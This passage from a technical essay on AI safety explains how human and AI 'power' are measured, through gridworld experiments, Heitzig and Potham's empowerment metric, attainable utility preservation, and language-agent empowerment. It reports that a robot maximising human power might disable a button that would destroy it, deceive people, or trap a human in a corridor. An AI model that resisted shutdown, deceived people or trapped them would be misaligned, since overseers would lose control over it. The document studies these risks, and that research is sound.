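The main experiment used a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 combinations of positions. The agents' goals were statistically independent, and at first the agents could pass through each other. With a discount rate of 0.1, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when it was at a junction, where the AI had more moves. Across all 961 combinations, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.54. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other even though their goals were unrelated, which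 Harris and simonsdsuo call *instrumental misalignment by default*. In an earlier experiment on a 3 × 3 grid, the correlation between the agents' POWERs stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

The AI's position matters even when it can't get in the human's way, because the reward functions give a separate random reward to every combination of positions. A human might value a junction highly when the AI is in one cell and hardly at all when it is in the next. The human can't anticipate which way the trained AI will go, so each of the human's moves is worth roughly the average of three random rewards if the AI has three possible moves, and the average of four if it has four. Averages of more rewards lie closer to 1/2, so the best of them tends to be lower. For a human with four moves, this rough calculation gives 0.67 when the AI has three moves and 0.65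 when it has four, close to the reported figures. A human who knew the AI's next move could pick the best of four exact rewards, worth 0.8 on average.

Much of the conflict in this version therefore arises because the human cannot predict the AI and has goals that depend on exactly where the AI is. If the human cared only about its own position, the AI's position would not matter until the two could obstruct each other.

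Harris and simonsdsuo then added an obstruction by forbidding the agents from occupying the same cell. The table shows how this changed the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule made the correlation less negative. Standing next to each other now restricted both agents, so both had a reason to avoid it. For far-sighted agents, the rule made the correlation more negative, because the AI could now trap the human. One corridor in the maze is a dead end. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's was low, when the human was inside the corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit.

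This second result is better evidence of competition, since the AI can take away the human's options. The researchers noticed that the advantage of blocking appeared fairly abruptly at discount rates somewhere above 0.9, but they did not report systematic figures. The result still comes from one corridor in one small maze, and the assumption about learning speeds stops the human from adapting, whereas a person who had been trapped there once would probably avoid the corridor.

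The experiments and Stavrianos's theorem treat a reward function as an agent's goal. Turner now considers this a mistake and has added a warning about it to the copy of Stavrianos's post on his own website.

### Whose abilities should count?

Suppose a robot is designed to avoid reducing a person's power, and it considers locking her in one room of a building with ten. The door has a panel that opens it if she enters the right sequence, but no human could find the sequence. With independent uniform rewards and a patient person, the options compare as follows:

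| | Free to choose a room | Locked in | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Policies she could find | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

A robot that measured her power with optimal policies would conclude that locking the door does her no harm. Measuring power this way also made the captive facing the soldiers look powerful. To judge whether an action harms her, the robot should measure her power using her own limits rather than its own or those of an ideal agent.

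Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build such limits into their measure. They want an AI system to increase human power without having to guess what anyone currently wants. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach, and V(s, g) is the probability that she would reach goal *g* from state *s* if she pursued it. Her power, in bits, is

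W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all her possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (they suggest 2) so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. If the person's possible goals are to end the day in each of the ten rooms, her power falls from 3.3 bits to almost 0 when the robot locks the door, because she has almost no chance of reaching the other nine.

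The probabilities come from a model of how people make decisions. The person sometimes follows habit or a social norm. Otherwise she is Boltzmann-rational, so she usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes. She may also be wrong about what other people will do, and she plans cautiously, as if the robot might take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding. The robot then estimates how well these plans would actually turn out. This model plays the role of the policy function pol, since it takes a goal and returns what this person would do to pursue it.

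Allowing for human mistakes changes how many options a robot should offer. Suppose each of *k* buttons reliably achieves a different goal, and a person with rationality parameter β presses the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Heitzig and Potham show that her power is highest when *k* is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 buttons.

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Her power in bits | Power in bits if she never made mistakes |
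|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.4 | 10.0 |

The last column is also her empowerment, which measures how much her actions can influence later states. A robot that maximised her empowerment would keep adding buttons.

Under this model, the robot also has a reason to check its instructions. In Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a person orders one of two actions and makes a mistake 10% of the time. With a discount rate of 0.99, her discounted chance of getting the action she wants is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once. This rises to 0.96 if the robot asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers differ. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it slightly, because it adds delay and she may mistakenly fail to confirm a correct order.

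The 2025 paper combines several people's power by giving each person a score of −1/2^W and adding up the scores. (It then transforms the total to discourage trading power now for power later.) Taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers her score from −0.5 to −1. Someone else with 1 bit of power also has a score of −0.5, and because scores never rise above 0, no increase in that person's power can make up for the loss.

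Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated a person from the place she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The method can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a simple case, but the robot might have behaved the same way without modelling human limits, because unlocking a door increases a person's power by almost any measure.

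The 2026 paper derives a similar formula from axioms, such as the requirement that adding a goal a person can't reach leaves her power unchanged. It also predicts that a robot that helps someone will usually let her pause it, but will often disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce what she can achieve. So even maximising human power can give a robot an instrumental reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham add that the robot might deceive people about one another if their mistaken beliefs helped them coordinate, and that it might inadvertently gain power through research that only it could understand.

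This measure depends on the robot's model of the person. If the robot overestimates her abilities, it may predict that she could open the locked door, and so treat locking it as doing little harm. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model. Measuring power by a person's present abilities also gives less protection to someone who can do less. A person who knows how to reach only two of the ten rooms loses 1 bit when the door locks, while a person who can reach all ten loses 3.3 bits.

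### Learning what an agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation, Turner's method for discouraging an AI system from gaining or losing power, measures the system's own abilities instead of a person's. In a simplified form, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

R is the reward for the agent's task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over *n* other goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's estimate of how much reward it could eventually earn for goal *i* after taking action *a*. The agent learns these Q-values from experience, so the penalty reflects what it has learned to do. If it has learned badly, the penalty can differ greatly from the true change in its optimal value.

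The estimates can leave out routes the agent hasn't discovered, as they did at the fork. For example, if an agent doesn't know that a key opens a vault, the goal of getting into the vault adds nothing to the penalty for picking up the key. But the agent will still have the key when it learns that it opens the vault.

Errors can also create penalties where there should be none. Suppose an action makes no difference to any of the other goals, but each Q-value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The penalty uses absolute differences, so the errors don't cancel, and the average penalty is about 0.056λ. An agent with poor estimates may avoid harmless actions as a result.

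The method protects people only indirectly, because an agent that gains little power is less able to take theirs. Heitzig and Potham point out that the method measures what an action rules out for the agent, not for a human. If locking a person in her room makes no difference to the robot's other goals, the penalty is zero, however accurate the robot's Q-values are.

### Measuring language-model agents

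Q-values exist only for agents trained to estimate them. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead uses text describing what an agent reads, what it does and what happens next. The paper defines *effective empowerment* as the influence of an agent's actions on what follows, measured as mutual information and averaged over the states its policy leads it to. That policy depends on both the language model and the prompt, which can include instructions, memories and earlier reasoning, so the same model can have different effective empowerment with a different prompt.

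Effective empowerment measures the agent as it behaves, whereas ordinary empowerment also counts opportunities the agent never uses. This makes effective empowerment conceptually closer to suboptimal POWER. The paper proposes it as a proxy for an agent's general capability and links higher empowerment to higher expected reward when rewards are uniformly distributed.

The proxy can fail in simple cases. Suppose an agent has four tools, each with a different effect. If it picks one at random, its actions carry 2 bits of information about what happens next, even though it isn't pursuing a goal. If it always picks the right tool for its task, its actions carry no information, because an observer could have predicted them. Now suppose the agent receives one of four equally likely instructions and uses the right tool for each. If we leave the instruction out of the description of its state, it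 also scores 2 bits, but here the score reflects an ability to achieve goals.

Measuring success directly avoids this problem. Suppose evaluators put two language models into identical copies of a simulated company network and ask each to break into a database. The first succeeds in 80% of its attempts and the second in 50%. The environment, and therefore its optimal value for this goal, is the same for both, so the difference must come from what each model can find and carry out. But power is an average over many goals. If the first model succeeds only 10% of the time at each of three other goals (repairing the network, tracing a fault and restoring a backup), its average over the four is 27.5%. If the second succeeds 50% of the time at each of the four, its average is 50%, and it has more power in the same network despite being worse at breaking in.
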